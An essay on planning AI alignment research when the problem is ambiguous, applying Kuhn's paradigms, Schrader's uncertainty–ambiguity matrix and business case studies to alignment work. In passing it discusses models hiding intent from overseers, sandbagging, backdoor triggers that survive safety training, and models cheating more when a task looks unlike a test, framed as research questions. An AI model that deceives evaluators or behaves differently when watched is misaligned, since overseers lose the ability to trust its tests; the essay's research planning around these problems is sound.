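# Managing AI alignment research when the problem is still ambiguous

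## Alignment research, ambiguity and uncertainty

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have alignment teams. Universities, non-profit and government institutes, and grant-funded independent researchers do the rest of the work. Some researchers train models to follow written rules of conduct, others search a neural network for the computations behind its behaviour or build tests to catch a model deceiving its overseers, and a few do mostly theoretical work on what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. The people who run or fund this research have to plan it before researchers have agreed on what the problem is.

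*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, when researchers used it about very advanced future systems that might escape human control. Academics and industry researchers then adopted it for other purposes. "Aligned" describes a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what has to match what. The paper finds three common answers. Under *task reliability*, a system is aligned if its measurable behaviour fits its developers' intentions, and a model that invents facts is to that extent misaligned. *Social judiciousness* applies to the system as people actually use it. A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers wished, still fails if it worsens polarisation. *Takeover avoidance* concerns the goals that a highly capable future system would pursue, including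 goals it might hide until nobody could interfere.

Work towards one of these goals can count against another. Getting a system to invent fewer facts makes it a more reliable product and reduces misinformation. Jha and colleagues note that a researcher worried about takeover may still object, because the same work makes the system more competent, and a competent system with bad goals is better at scheming against the people who check it.

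That is one reason why "solved" has no agreed meaning. Another is that people with much the same worry define success differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), distinguishes solving the problem for superintelligent systems from avoiding it, handling it, or solving it forever. His earlier notes of the same title include among the conditions for solving it that people have avoided a bad form of AI takeover and that they have built the dangerous kind of system. A world that stayed safe by never building such a system would therefore have avoided the problem without solving it. Ryan Greenblatt thinks in terms of the remaining risk. He estimates, in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the existential risk from misalignment might fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Großmann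 (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values are not stable or identifiable enough to define a point at which alignment is solved, and that aligning every single system would still leave harms that arise when many people and machines interact.

Judgements of current models do not settle the matter either. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, such as compliance with a written specification, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, in a post titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. His colleague Jan Leike titled a January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* and wrote beneath the title that it increasingly looks solvable.

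### What "pre-paradigmatic" claims

Researchers often call alignment pre-paradigmatic, though others dispute this. The word goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm starts with an achievement that is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and that leaves them problems to work on. The achievement also gives them shared concepts, methods and standards of good work.

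In the first of Kuhn's four stages, before there is a paradigm, schools compete. Until the end of the seventeenth century, there was no single accepted view of light. One school held that light was particles given off by bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third that something came out of the eye and acted on the medium. Each school treated the effects it could explain best as the central ones. Every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much against the other schools as about nature.

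Once a paradigm wins, *normal science* begins. The paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools for solving them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. A *crisis* comes when scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can deal with its most troubling failures, which Kuhn calls anomalies. If a rival then replaces it, the field has gone through a *revolution*, or paradigm shift. This changes which problems scientists regard as legitimate and what they accept as a solution.

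The history of electricity shows how a field gets out of the early stage. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters. Those who thought it was a fluid concentrated on conduction, and several of them had the idea of bottling it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar became the best argument for his theory, which became the paradigm even though it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon: "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." This is a good argument for committing to some view of the problem, even a faulty one. But the rival schools had also committed to views, some of them to attraction as the basic effect, and they could not explain conduction.

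Calling alignment research "pre-paradigmatic" means that its researchers do not share starting points, cannot agree which observations matter most, and must use much of their writing to argue for foundations. The term does not imply that they are unscientific, since Newton drew on concepts and techniques from all the pre-paradigm schools of optics. It also does not imply that a paradigm is coming, and Kuhn left open whether parts of social science had ever acquired one. The term may not fit alignment exactly. Kuhn sets medicine, technology and law apart when he describes how a paradigm turns a group of researchers into a profession, because those fields exist to meet an outside social need, and alignment also has such a need.

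Kuhn's stages describe whole fields over decades, but a manager plans a project for next year. One project in a pre-paradigmatic field can have a clear question while another has none, so managers need a distinction that applies to individual projects.

### Uncertainty and two levels of ambiguity

Schrader, Riggs and Smith (1993), in *Choice over Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Technical Problem Solving*, supply one. They were writing about engineering, and they complained that research on the subject used "uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as if the words were interchangeable. Their definitions turn on what the person solving the problem takes for granted:

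- *Uncertainty*: the solver takes the structure of the problem as given, including which variables matter, and lacks only good enough values for them.
- *Ambiguity level 1*: the solver takes the list of possibly relevant variables as given, but still has to work out how they relate to each other and what procedure would solve the problem.
- *Ambiguity level 2*: the solver has to work out the list of variables too.

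All three describe a person's view of a problem, and Schrader and colleagues use a coin toss to show that people can view the same problem in several ways. Most people learn at school to treat the toss as a known risk, with heads and tails equally likely and nothing to investigate. A more careful player might assume that heads comes up in some fixed but unknown proportion of tosses. This player faces uncertainty, and can estimate the proportion better by tossing the coin repeatedly and applying Bayes' theorem. If every proportion seemed equally likely at the start, then after *h* heads in *n* tosses the chance of heads on the next toss is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Seven heads in ten tosses give 8/12, or about 67%.

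Another player might doubt that there is a fixed proportion. Perhaps the coin is bent, or the result depends on how one throws it, or the coin can land on its edge, an outcome missing from the calculation above. This player has made the problem ambiguous. Schrader and colleagues do not sort these doubts by level, but their definitions make it easy. Someone who has decided to study the bend and the throw, but does not know how they combine, is at level 1. Someone still asking what else might matter, or what the possible outcomes are, is at level 2.

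Their other example is closer to a manager's work. In a semiconductor plant, about half the chips started turn out usable, and the weekly figure varies between 40% and 60%. The production manager can start twice as many chips as the plant needs. Or he can trust his understanding of what drives the yield, and measure the quality of the photoresist (a light-sensitive coating), the complexity of the chips and who is running the line. If he trusts that list of factors but not his understanding of how they affect yield, he is at level 1. If he looks for causes that are not on the list, such as humidity or room temperature, he is at level 2. According to Schrader and colleagues, nobody can say in advance which framing is right, although it may be possible to say afterwards that one worked better.

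People seldom make this choice deliberately. Schrader and colleagues expect a team that has solved similar-looking problems before to reuse its old model and see little ambiguity. They expect the same of organisations that control their members tightly and of teams with specialised equipment. For example, a chemistry laboratory that has bought a supercomputer will tend to prefer problems that suit molecular modelling. By the same reasoning, an alignment team with a large suite of automated tests will tend to see problems that the tests can measure. Schrader and colleagues offer their propositions for testing, with examples from earlier studies but no data of their own. The propositions are plausible, and they give a manager a reason to ask why a team is confident in its question.

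### Why more data does not reduce ambiguity

A person facing uncertainty already has a model of the problem, which determines what information to collect and how to combine it, so reducing uncertainty mostly means gathering information. Under ambiguity, there is no trusted model yet. Schrader and colleagues describe the work as building models, negotiating over them, framing and reframing the problem, and testing whether a model helps.

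A coin toss shows what goes wrong when someone confuses ambiguity with uncertainty. Suppose two people take turns throwing a coin, and one gets heads 80% of the time while the other gets heads 20% of the time. An observer who records only heads and tails will find that about half the tosses are heads. A thousand more tosses will make that estimate more precise, but the observer will still guess right only half the time, because the record leaves out who threw the coin. Someone who also recorded the thrower could guess right 80% of the time.

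An alignment team can fall into the same trap. If it equates alignment with a low rate of false answers, it can run more tests and measure that rate more precisely. But the three groups that Jha and colleagues describe disagree about whether a low rate of false answers is what one should want from an aligned system, and more of the same tests won't settle that. Their disagreement is ambiguity at level 2, because it concerns which variables belong in the problem.

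In practice the two kinds of work alternate. A problem solver forms a rough model, tries it on a little data, refines it or throws it out, and collects data in bulk only once the model seems to fit. So a manager can list the tasks in advance for the part of a project that is merely uncertain. For the ambiguous part, the manager can plan how people will search, but not what they will end up working on.

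### The decision theorists' ambiguity

Economists and decision theorists use "ambiguity" differently, to mean uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people knowingly break the statistician Leonard Savage's rules of rational choice. In one, there are two urns, each with 100 balls, some red and some black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the player doesn't know the mix in the other. Most people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins the prize. Let *p* be the probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn when red wins implies that *p* is below 0.5. Preferring it when black wins implies that 1 − *p* is below 0.5, so *p* is above 0.5. No value of *p* satisfies both. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and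 Ambiguity Aversion*, observe that such choices contradict the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent people's uncertain beliefs.

The obituary *Daniel Ellsberg has died* (2023) points out that Ellsberg used "ambiguity" to mean a quality of the information a person has: its amount, type, reliability and consistency. Later theorists came to use the word wherever there are no well-defined probabilities.

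The unknown urn is a case of uncertainty as Schrader and colleagues define it, because the player knows the colours, the number of balls and the rule for winning, and lacks one value. A few trial draws would help. The urn would become ambiguous in their sense if the player suspected that someone was changing the contents between draws. Ellsberg found that many people act conservatively in the situations he studied, as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. Such caution can be sensible when a value is missing, but it doesn't help people discover a variable that nobody has thought of.

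### Analysis and interpretation

Richard Lester, a nuclear engineer, and Michael Piore, an economist, both of MIT, arrived at a similar division by talking to companies. Their book *Innovation: The Missing Dimension* (2004) draws on case studies of product development from the 1990s. *A Critical View of Schumpeter's 'Theory' of Innovation* (Piore, 2007) lists three industries: cellular telephones, medical devices, and garments, chiefly blue jeans. Lester added cars in a 2005 talk, which Dumez wrote up in *Comprendre l'innovation* (2005). The researchers chose firms in North America, Europe and Japan, and found the same two processes everywhere, although they had expected engineering, science and fashion to produce different kinds of innovation.

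Lester and Piore called one process *analysis*. Developers set goals for a product, pick a few feasible designs, split each design into independent parts, optimise the parts and choose the best result. Engineering and business schools teach this, and the managers they interviewed described it fluently. The other process, *interpretation*, has to come first when nobody knows what the product is. Engineers, designers and possible users talk, apparently without direction, try out uses for a technology and slowly learn to understand each other, until the broad character of a product emerges. The managers had hardly any vocabulary for this process, and told the interviewers that you have to kiss a lot of frogs. A manager leads it more by bringing people together than by setting targets.

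The cellular telephone brought together radio engineers, who expected signals to vary and fixed faults by tinkering, and telephone engineers, who found a lost call almost unthinkable. At first they were designing a car phone, and it was unclear who would want one. In the jeans case, Levi Strauss had to work with textile makers, garment factories and the industrial laundries whose finishing methods, such as stone washing, had begun to drive fashion. One of the medical companies had a way to monitor an organ by its electrical signals but no clear use for it, because doctors already monitored most organs well enough or had no need to. The company settled on the brain under anaesthesia, and then had to learn how an already crowded operating room worked before it could fit its machine in.

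Asking customers what they want does not resolve the difficulty. Dumez records Lester's example of Chrysler, which was considering a second sliding door on the driver's side of its minivan. Consumer panels overwhelmingly rejected the door as dangerous for children. Chrysler built it anyway, and the car sold very well.

Interpretation is close to what Schrader and colleagues call reducing ambiguity. They see ambiguity as something to get rid of, although they think admitting it may lead to a more original result. Lester and Piore treat it as a resource for as long as the conversation lasts. They also see analysis and interpretation as opposed, because analysis works toward clarity and completion while interpretation has no natural end. Michael Borrus, who reviewed the book in Issues in Science and Technology's *Tech talk* (2005), thought this division too neat. In start-ups, he wrote, feedback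 often keeps changing the product while engineers are already fixing its specifications. Paul Duguid, a discussant at Lester's talk, doubted more fundamentally that conversation alone could reconcile practitioners whose views of the world differ radically.

Duguid's doubt seems especially serious for alignment, where people disagree about values as well as techniques. Also, a company that makes telephones or jeans finds out from its sales whether it designed the right thing, but a team working on the dangers of systems nobody has built yet gets no such feedback, at least not in time to use it.

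Alignment groups still face the choice described in the case studies. Lester warned that if the conversation never stops, nothing reaches the market, and if it stops too early, the range of possible products shrinks. The head of an alignment research group must similarly decide how much staff time to devote to finding the question and how much to answering one the group has already settled on.

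## Judging which parts of the alignment problem are unsettled

To divide staff time this way, a research head has to know which questions are still open. Asking whether alignment as a whole is pre-paradigmatic doesn't help much, because researchers disagree about the answer and often have different parts of the field in mind.

Jha and colleagues give good reasons to think that the goal itself is unsettled. They describe several cases where work towards one of their three concepts of alignment may not help the others, so it matters which one developers pursue. Suppose developers train a model to write out its reasoning in a way that never looks objectionable. They have succeeded by the standard of task reliability, but someone worried about takeover may think they have made things worse, because the model may keep the unwanted behaviour and learn to hide its intent. A similar conflict can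 arise with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Better access to facts makes it easier for a model to contradict a mistaken user, but it may also increase the model's *situational awareness*, its knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, which would help a badly aligned model deceive its overseers.

Such conflicts may be rare. Jha and colleagues concede that some projects serve everyone. For example, filtering the training data may reduce both social harms and the risk of takeover while leaving the model almost as useful. But they say they have found no published argument that the three aims agree in general. They haven't counted the conflicts either, though they propose research questions that would measure some of them. Meanwhile, a team that filters training data can proceed without first agreeing on what alignment means, but a team that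 works on sycophancy should discuss it.

### Does interpretability have a paradigm?

*Mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, is often called pre-paradigmatic. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at the company Goodfire, argues that the field took over a ready-made paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of minds as networks of simple units. It inherited the ideas that a network represents things, that it can spread one representation over many neurons, and that it builds abstract concepts from simpler ones. Its methods are also similar. Neuroscientists cool or burn brain tissue to see what stops working, and interpretability researchers switch off part of a network. The two fields even have similar standards for a good result. Neuroscientists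 reported a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers reported one in an artificial network that responds to Donald Trump.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees smaller ones that he calls waves. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Some people in deep learning doubted that deep networks had any interesting internal structure, so finding some was a contribution. But many neurons turned out to be *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues published a detailed study of superposition, one possible explanation for this. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features. Researchers then turned to *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into many parts, few of them active at once, in the hope that each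 part has a readable meaning.

These tools had anomalies of their own. A small sparse autoencoder misses features, and a larger one finds features that further analysis can break up again. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature. Attempts to use the tools for practical tasks have had mixed results, and Sharkey thinks a 2025 paper by Smith and colleagues put the field into a crisis. He suggests a third wave might come from *parameter decomposition*, which his team works on. This method splits the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) into components, instead of splitting its activity. The components have to add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them to process any one input. Sharkey says the method is not yet robust or scalable enough to show that it removes the anomalies.

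Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, doubted that breaking up weights was much different from breaking up activity. He also asked what researchers should do differently if the field does have a paradigm. Sharkey answered that he wasn't sure the question was "very action-relevant". He had already granted in the post that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. Another commenter preferred to say that the field "lacks good paradigms". A third wanted a special word for fields like that, because they have a lot in common, including how people should do research in them.

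The two sides disagree less than the post's title suggests. Both can accept that interpretability has shared tools and that nobody can say exactly what a feature is, and knowing these two things is more useful to a manager than the label. For example, sparse autoencoders tend to underestimate how active each feature is, a fault known as shrinkage. Several groups set out to correct it, and a manager could specify such a project in advance. Nobody could specify a project to find out what a feature is in that way, although the same people might work on both in the same year.

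Interpretability researchers were still divided in 2026. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned their programme around a debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), ambitious researchers look for the one true algorithm that a network carries out, while pragmatic ones want explanations that are useful for a particular purpose. A November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), sorts the work into three "complementary paradigms", including analysing finished networks and designing networks that people can read from the start. Kuhn's paradigms replace one another, so the review must mean something closer to "approach", and people now use "paradigm" too loosely for it to be useful in planning.

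### Questions that experiments may not settle

A single paradigm for alignment research might not be desirable yet. Alignment is more a problem to solve than a phenomenon to explain, which makes both of the obvious ways to build a paradigm risky. One way is to organise the field around a basic concept such as agency, in the hope that understanding it would make the solution plain. But the first paradigm of a science has seldom suited the questions that later scientists thought fundamental, and replacing it has taken decades or longer. The other way is to fix a definition of the problem, including which AI systems it covers and what counts as good behaviour, but researchers could then make steady progress on what is perhaps the wrong problem.

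When alignment researchers debated these dangers in 2021, some replied that they knew of nobody who wanted to force a paradigm on the field, and asked what anyone should do differently. One modest answer from that exchange was that whoever proposes a solution should write down what kind of AI system and what kind of good behaviour it assumes, so that others can tell whether they object to the solution or to its assumptions.

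*Disagreements about Alignment* explains why somebody has to examine such assumptions deliberately. In physics, rival theories usually predict different results for some feasible experiment. Classical mechanics wrongly predicted the light that hot bodies emit, quantum mechanics predicted it correctly, and physicists changed their minds. But two approaches to alignment may differ only in what they predict about systems more capable than any we can test now. Some researchers expect methods that work on today's systems to work on those too, while others think success today is no evidence about them. The essay calls work within an approach "rowing" and work on whether its foundations are sound "steering", and it recommends devoting at least some resources to steering.

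Some questions in the field can still be tested. Transformer reported that parts of alignment were proving easier than researchers had feared, while the hardest problem remained untouched. Methods that suit one part may not suit another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes rules for the field, including preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data. That rule is good for measuring how often a model deceives its users, but it is hard to follow when researchers do not yet know what to count as deception.

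Other questions stay open because they are partly about values. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that empirical alignment research is strongly value-laden, more so than many other sciences. One reason he gives is that its results often contain "mixed claims", which are causal or statistical claims in which at least one variable depends on a value judgement. "This training made the model less harmful" is a mixed claim, because people disagree about what is harmful. His other reason is that the research carries a high *inductive risk*, meaning that researchers can easily be wrong and some errors may be worse than others. Calling a dangerous system aligned may do far more damage than calling a safe system misaligned, so the researcher's values affect how much evidence is enough.

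One could object that researchers can leave the values to others and report only conditional results, such as how well a method works under a given definition of "harmless". Dung agrees that this can help with some assumptions, but he says researchers seldom do it. None of the abstracts of the empirical studies he uses as examples identifies an assumption as ethical or normative. He has not surveyed the field systematically, and he accepts that some of it, such as basic interpretability research on very simple systems, may be much less value-laden.

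He also thinks some strands of alignment research are unified enough for philosophers to study as a science. Researchers test a recognisable set of techniques and build on each other's results. In one of his examples, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that standard alignment techniques sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. Such an experiment has a clear question and answer, whatever one thinks of the field's foundations. It is much less clear how far the result applies to a system that has developed hidden goals on its own.

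A manager has to judge separately whether each question is settled. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model, so nobody can reach a "fully aligned end state". If they are right, some questions will always be open, and a group that waited for all of them to close would never start.

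### The uncertainty–ambiguity matrix

Schrader and colleagues provide a way to sort questions by uncertainty and ambiguity. They treat these as separate scales because a person can know a lot about the values of variables and little about how they fit together, or the reverse. Uncertainty is either low or high, and ambiguity is low, at level 1 or at level 2. One of the six combinations is impossible because nobody can be sure of the values of variables without knowing which variables they are. The production manager at the chip plant, where about half the chips turn out usable, can therefore frame his problem in five ways.

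| Framing | What the manager takes as known | What he does next |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, low ambiguity | The yield is 50%, and that is simply how the process is | Starts twice as many chips as the plant needs |
| High uncertainty, low ambiguity | Which factors matter and how they determine the yield | Measures the photoresist, the complexity of the chips and who is running the line, and puts the values into his model |
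| Low uncertainty, ambiguity level 1 | Which factors matter, and their values | Works out how the factors affect the yield and how to predict it from them |
| High uncertainty, ambiguity level 1 | Which factors matter | Finds good measures of the factors and also works out how they affect the yield |
| High uncertainty, ambiguity level 2 | Only that his list of factors may be wrong | Looks for other causes, such as humidity or particles in the air, before working out their effects |

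Every row after the first requires more of the manager. Doubling the production run is cheap and quick, and if chips cost little and the yield stays near 50%, anything more elaborate wastes money. But if the yield suddenly drops to 20%, he can't use the rule to explain why.

The framing also affects which people and equipment he will need. Schrader and colleagues expect that an organisation can usually reduce uncertainty with the kinds it already has. To reduce ambiguity, it may need kinds it has never used, such as a chemist in a firm of mechanical engineers. This is a practical reason to judge whether the problem is uncertain or ambiguous before hiring.

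Work on a problem reduces both its ambiguity and its uncertainty, so the problem moves to a different row. A diagnosis is therefore out of date after a few months of good work, and somebody has to repeat it.

### How to look for factors nobody has thought of

Loch, Solt and Bailey (2006), in *Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture*, think that a manager facing level 2 ambiguity can find out where variables are likely to be missing, even though he cannot list them.

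A venture's payoff can be written as Π(*ω*, *A*), where *A* is what the team does and *ω* = (*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, …, *w*_N) is everything in the world that affects the result. The team knows about only the first *n* influences. It treats the other *N* − *n* as fixed, usually without noticing the assumption. A conventional list of risks doesn't help, because the team can list only the influences it knows about.

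They propose splitting the problem into *K* parts, so that Π = *f*(Π₁(*S*₁), …, Π_K(*S*_K)), where each part depends on only some of the influences. The parts may share a few influences. For each part, the team then asks how much experience it has with that part, how many of the known influences it has met before, how many are new, and how many tests it has done. The answers give a rough rating of how likely the team is to be missing something important in that part.

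Loch and colleagues tried this on Escend Technologies, a Silicon Valley company founded in 1999. Escend sold software meant to connect makers of electronic components with their independent sales representatives. By the middle of 2003 it had spent $16 million of its investors' money, was losing $650,000 a month and wanted $6 million more. The chief executive kept reporting progress. The board at first thought the company was merely presenting itself badly, so its members rewrote the executive summary and the pitch to investors, but no new investor was interested.

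In July 2003 Elaine Bailey, a partner at one of the investment firms and the third author of the study, took over as interim chief executive. She had three weeks to decide whether her firm should put in more money. She interviewed all 30 employees and the four existing customers, and read expense reports and telephone records. It turned out that the company's $15 million of expected sales was really $256,000. She then divided the company's situation into ten parts and rated each one:

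- *Customer need* and *the readiness of the industry* had a high potential for unknown factors. Nobody could say why customers would buy the product, and no software of this kind had succeeded yet.
- *The product's missing functions* looked like a foreseeable problem, with possible surprises.
- *Management, the sales team, the number of staff, the scattered offices and the developers* were foreseeable problems, and *spending* was a matter of ordinary variation. An experienced investor knew what to do about all of these.
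- *Customer support* was not a problem at all. It was one of the company's strengths.

Bailey set targets and deadlines for the foreseeable problems and let go 25 of the 30 employees. For the parts with a high potential for surprises, her only plan was to ask questions. She visited customers, analysts, academics and investors who had turned Escend down. Her team kept a whiteboard that listed each assumption about customers next to questions that might challenge it. One assumption was that a component maker loses orders after an electronics company designs its part into a product but before production starts. The team asked how often such a design led to an order, how much money was lost when it didn't, and what influence the sales representatives had. They rewrote the board many times.

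After three weeks Bailey recommended investing, and Escend raised $7 million in August. In October she told the board that the original business model would not work. Over the following year, two things emerged that nobody had foreseen. The market for components was quickly becoming global, so the software needed several languages and currencies. Component makers were also moving from sales representatives to distributors, so the software had to serve distributors as well. The surprises were only in the parts Bailey's team had marked as vulnerable.

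This result is encouraging, but the person who made the diagnosis helped to write the study that judged it a success. Loch and colleagues also say that one case cannot establish a general rule and that no procedure is guaranteed to find every gap. Bailey had also once run a firm of sales representatives, so she may have known where to look. I expect an alignment group to find the same exercise harder, because it cannot visit the users of a system that does not exist. Still, the exercise takes only a few days of discussion, and even a poor rating would make people say which parts of their plan they have never tested.

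### One alignment problem framed three ways

Suppose a team wants to stop models from acting differently when tested. This is a sensible aim, because the team learns little from a safety test if the model behaves well only when it notices the test. But at least three different research projects could fit this aim.

If the team frames the problem as uncertainty, it assumes that the important variable is how often a model does some bad thing, such as cheating on a programming task, and that this rate depends on whether the task looks like a test. The team then needs only to measure the size of the difference, so it writes pairs of tasks, one obviously a test and the other like ordinary work, and runs a model on them. If the model cheats on 20 of 1,000 obvious tests and 50 of 1,000 realistic tasks, the gap is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8. The team can calculate how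 many tasks it needs for a more precise figure and set a date for finishing. It can then train the model until the gap disappears.

A colleague may object that the gap could disappear for several reasons, such as the model becoming more honest or learning to recognise the realistic tasks as tests. The problem is then ambiguous at level 1, because the team still trusts its list of variables, which might include the model's ability to recognise a test, its general capability and its training, but no longer knows how they are connected. Jha and colleagues raise a question of this type when they ask whether improving a model's situational awareness goes together with a greater capacity for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. A correlation would be a start, but more capable models might just be better at both. The team's next step is to run small experiments that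 each change one factor. It could tell the model that a task is or is not a test, or interfere with the internal signs that the model has recognised one, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A large experiment is worth running only after one account of the connections has held up in a few of these small ones.

At level 2 the team doubts whether its list of variables is the right one. It is unclear which differences between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use are bad. People act differently in a fire drill than in a fire, which is fine as long as they leave the building both times. Similarly, a model that takes a scenario for fiction might reasonably act as if it were fiction. It is also unclear what counts as a test, since a company may monitor its models in ordinary use as well. People with different concepts of alignment will add different variables. Someone concerned with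 social harms will want to include how real users behave over months, which a short test leaves out. Someone concerned with takeover will want to include what the model would do if nobody could stop it any more, a position that no ordinary task puts it in.

Running the paired tasks more times would not answer any of these questions. The team could next collect a few dozen cases in which a model acted differently, and ask people from several research groups to explain each case independently. A factor that appears in only some of the explanations is a candidate for the list. The team might end up with a narrower question, or discover that it does not want models to act the same way everywhere.

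Schrader and colleagues' definitions suggest an easy way to tell which kind of problem a team has. Before a project starts, several people can each list the factors they think determine the result and draw arrows to show which factors affect which. If their lists differ, the problem is ambiguous at level 2. If the lists agree but the arrows differ, the problem is ambiguous at level 1. If the drawings are the same, the problem is probably one of uncertainty, though everyone may have left out the same thing.

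The team can also split the problem, as Bailey did. It can schedule the writing of realistic tasks while it experiments on whether recognising a test causes the difference and keeps discussing which differences matter. That discussion will be partly about values, so Dung's advice is useful here. The team can report a gap of 3 points for all kinds of cheating and a second figure for cheating that could hurt somebody, so that readers who disagree about what matters can still use the measurement.

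### Why organisations see too little ambiguity

Schrader and colleagues suggest four influences that make a problem look clearer than it is. If they are right about how organisations frame problems, people in the same group may well leave out the same thing.

Past success leads a team to reuse its old model and encourages it to measure the old variables more finely. If the manager of the chip plant once improved a forecast by measuring his workers' experience, he will probably measure it again at the next plant, whether or not it matters there. An alignment team that made a chatbot more helpful by training it on users' ratings may use ratings again when it works on deception, even though users would give a successful deception good ratings.

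*Tight control* works in a similar way. An organisation may have explicit rules about how to solve problems, or newcomers may learn how things are done there. An outside funder can have the same effect by specifying some of the variables in a research contract. For example, a funder who offers a grant for better scores on a named safety test has already defined the problem.

There are also *few links between groups*. An engineer who never hears from another laboratory will miss the result that would contradict her view of the problem. In interpretability, for example, neuroscientists had described neurons that respond to mixtures of things perhaps as early as 1998. According to Sharkey, researchers identified them in deep artificial networks only in 2016, and treated them as a puzzle for years afterwards. He thinks knowing more neuroscience might have saved the field some time, though not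 a huge amount. One of his commenters complained that interpretability researchers had also ignored the wider literature on explainable AI, which had discussed many of the same problems.

The links between larger communities are weak too. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller studied two groups of researchers who both use the word "alignment" but often mean different things by it. Jha and colleagues report that the study found each group tends to cite its own members. They cautiously recommend that conferences have separate tracks and reviewers for the different concepts of alignment. Reviewers would then understand the papers better. But if Schrader and colleagues are right, authors would also meet fewer people who question their framing, so a conference that adopts the idea should find another way to bring the groups together.

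The last influence is *specialised tools and skills*, which lose their value if the problem turns out to be of another kind. Besides the chemistry laboratory with its supercomputer, Schrader and colleagues mention a research team whose choice of solution depended heavily on having a wind tunnel. Academic training can have the same effect, because people may not see how another discipline is relevant to their problem. Time and money not tied to any method should have the opposite effect, and might help a group admit that it does not understand its problem.

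These are propositions, not findings. Schrader and colleagues add that individuals differ in how much ambiguity they will accept, even in the same organisation with the same experience. The case of Escend's board, which mistook a failing business model for a bad presentation, broadly fits the propositions, but one can find a case to support almost any claim.

A group can also treat too much of a problem as open. Schrader and colleagues cite research on development groups that had little incentive to reduce ambiguity, and that wandered from idea to idea, missed their schedules and ran up high costs. They expect confusion and frustration when people open a question they have no means of closing. A manager who suspects that her group sees too little ambiguity would therefore do better to open only the one or two parts where a wrong assumption would waste the most work, and ask someone from outside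 the group to draw the arrows for those.

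## Evidence on defining a problem too early or too late

A group loses time if it opens too many questions and may spend years on the wrong problem if it opens too few. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would best compare these losses, which is to tell some research groups to define their problem in the first week and others to wait six months. The nearest evidence comes from studies of engineers sketching coffee cups, art students arranging still lifes, and managers looking back on their decisions, and from simulations of scientists. Most of it concerns *premature framing*, which means settling on a definition of a problem before there is enough evidence to choose it over the alternatives.

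### Designers who have seen an example

Psychologists have long known that a method that worked before can stop people from noticing a better one. *Idea fixation in design* recounts a classic experiment by Abraham Luchins in which people solved several problems with the same procedure and then met one that it could not solve. They stuck to the old procedure and missed an obvious solution.

In 1991 Jansson and Smith tried something similar with engineers. Student designers worked alone on open-ended tasks, such as designing a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some also received a picture of an existing solution with deliberate faults. According to Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso (2017), in *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, the students who saw the picture tended to repeat its main features,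 including the faults, even when told not to. Jansson and Smith called this *design fixation*. Most participants were in the final years of a mechanical engineering degree, but one experiment used professional engineers.

Other researchers then largely failed to reproduce the effect. In *Fixation Effects*, Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) investigated why by giving one of the original problems to designers from several disciplines, with either the original picture or a new one. Only designers from the original discipline who saw the original picture showed clear fixation. People may fixate most on examples that use principles they were trained in. If so, specialists are most at risk from examples in their own specialty.

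*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who had seen examples came up with ideas in fewer categories, and more of their ideas resembled the examples. But their ideas were more novel, and those that copied more from the examples tended to be of higher quality. The benefits were larger when the examples were few and uncommon. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example makes people search one remote part of the problem deeply instead of moving between different parts.

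So an example reduces variety but increases depth. This is a good trade if the example leads toward useful work, but a team with an ambiguous problem does not know whether it will.

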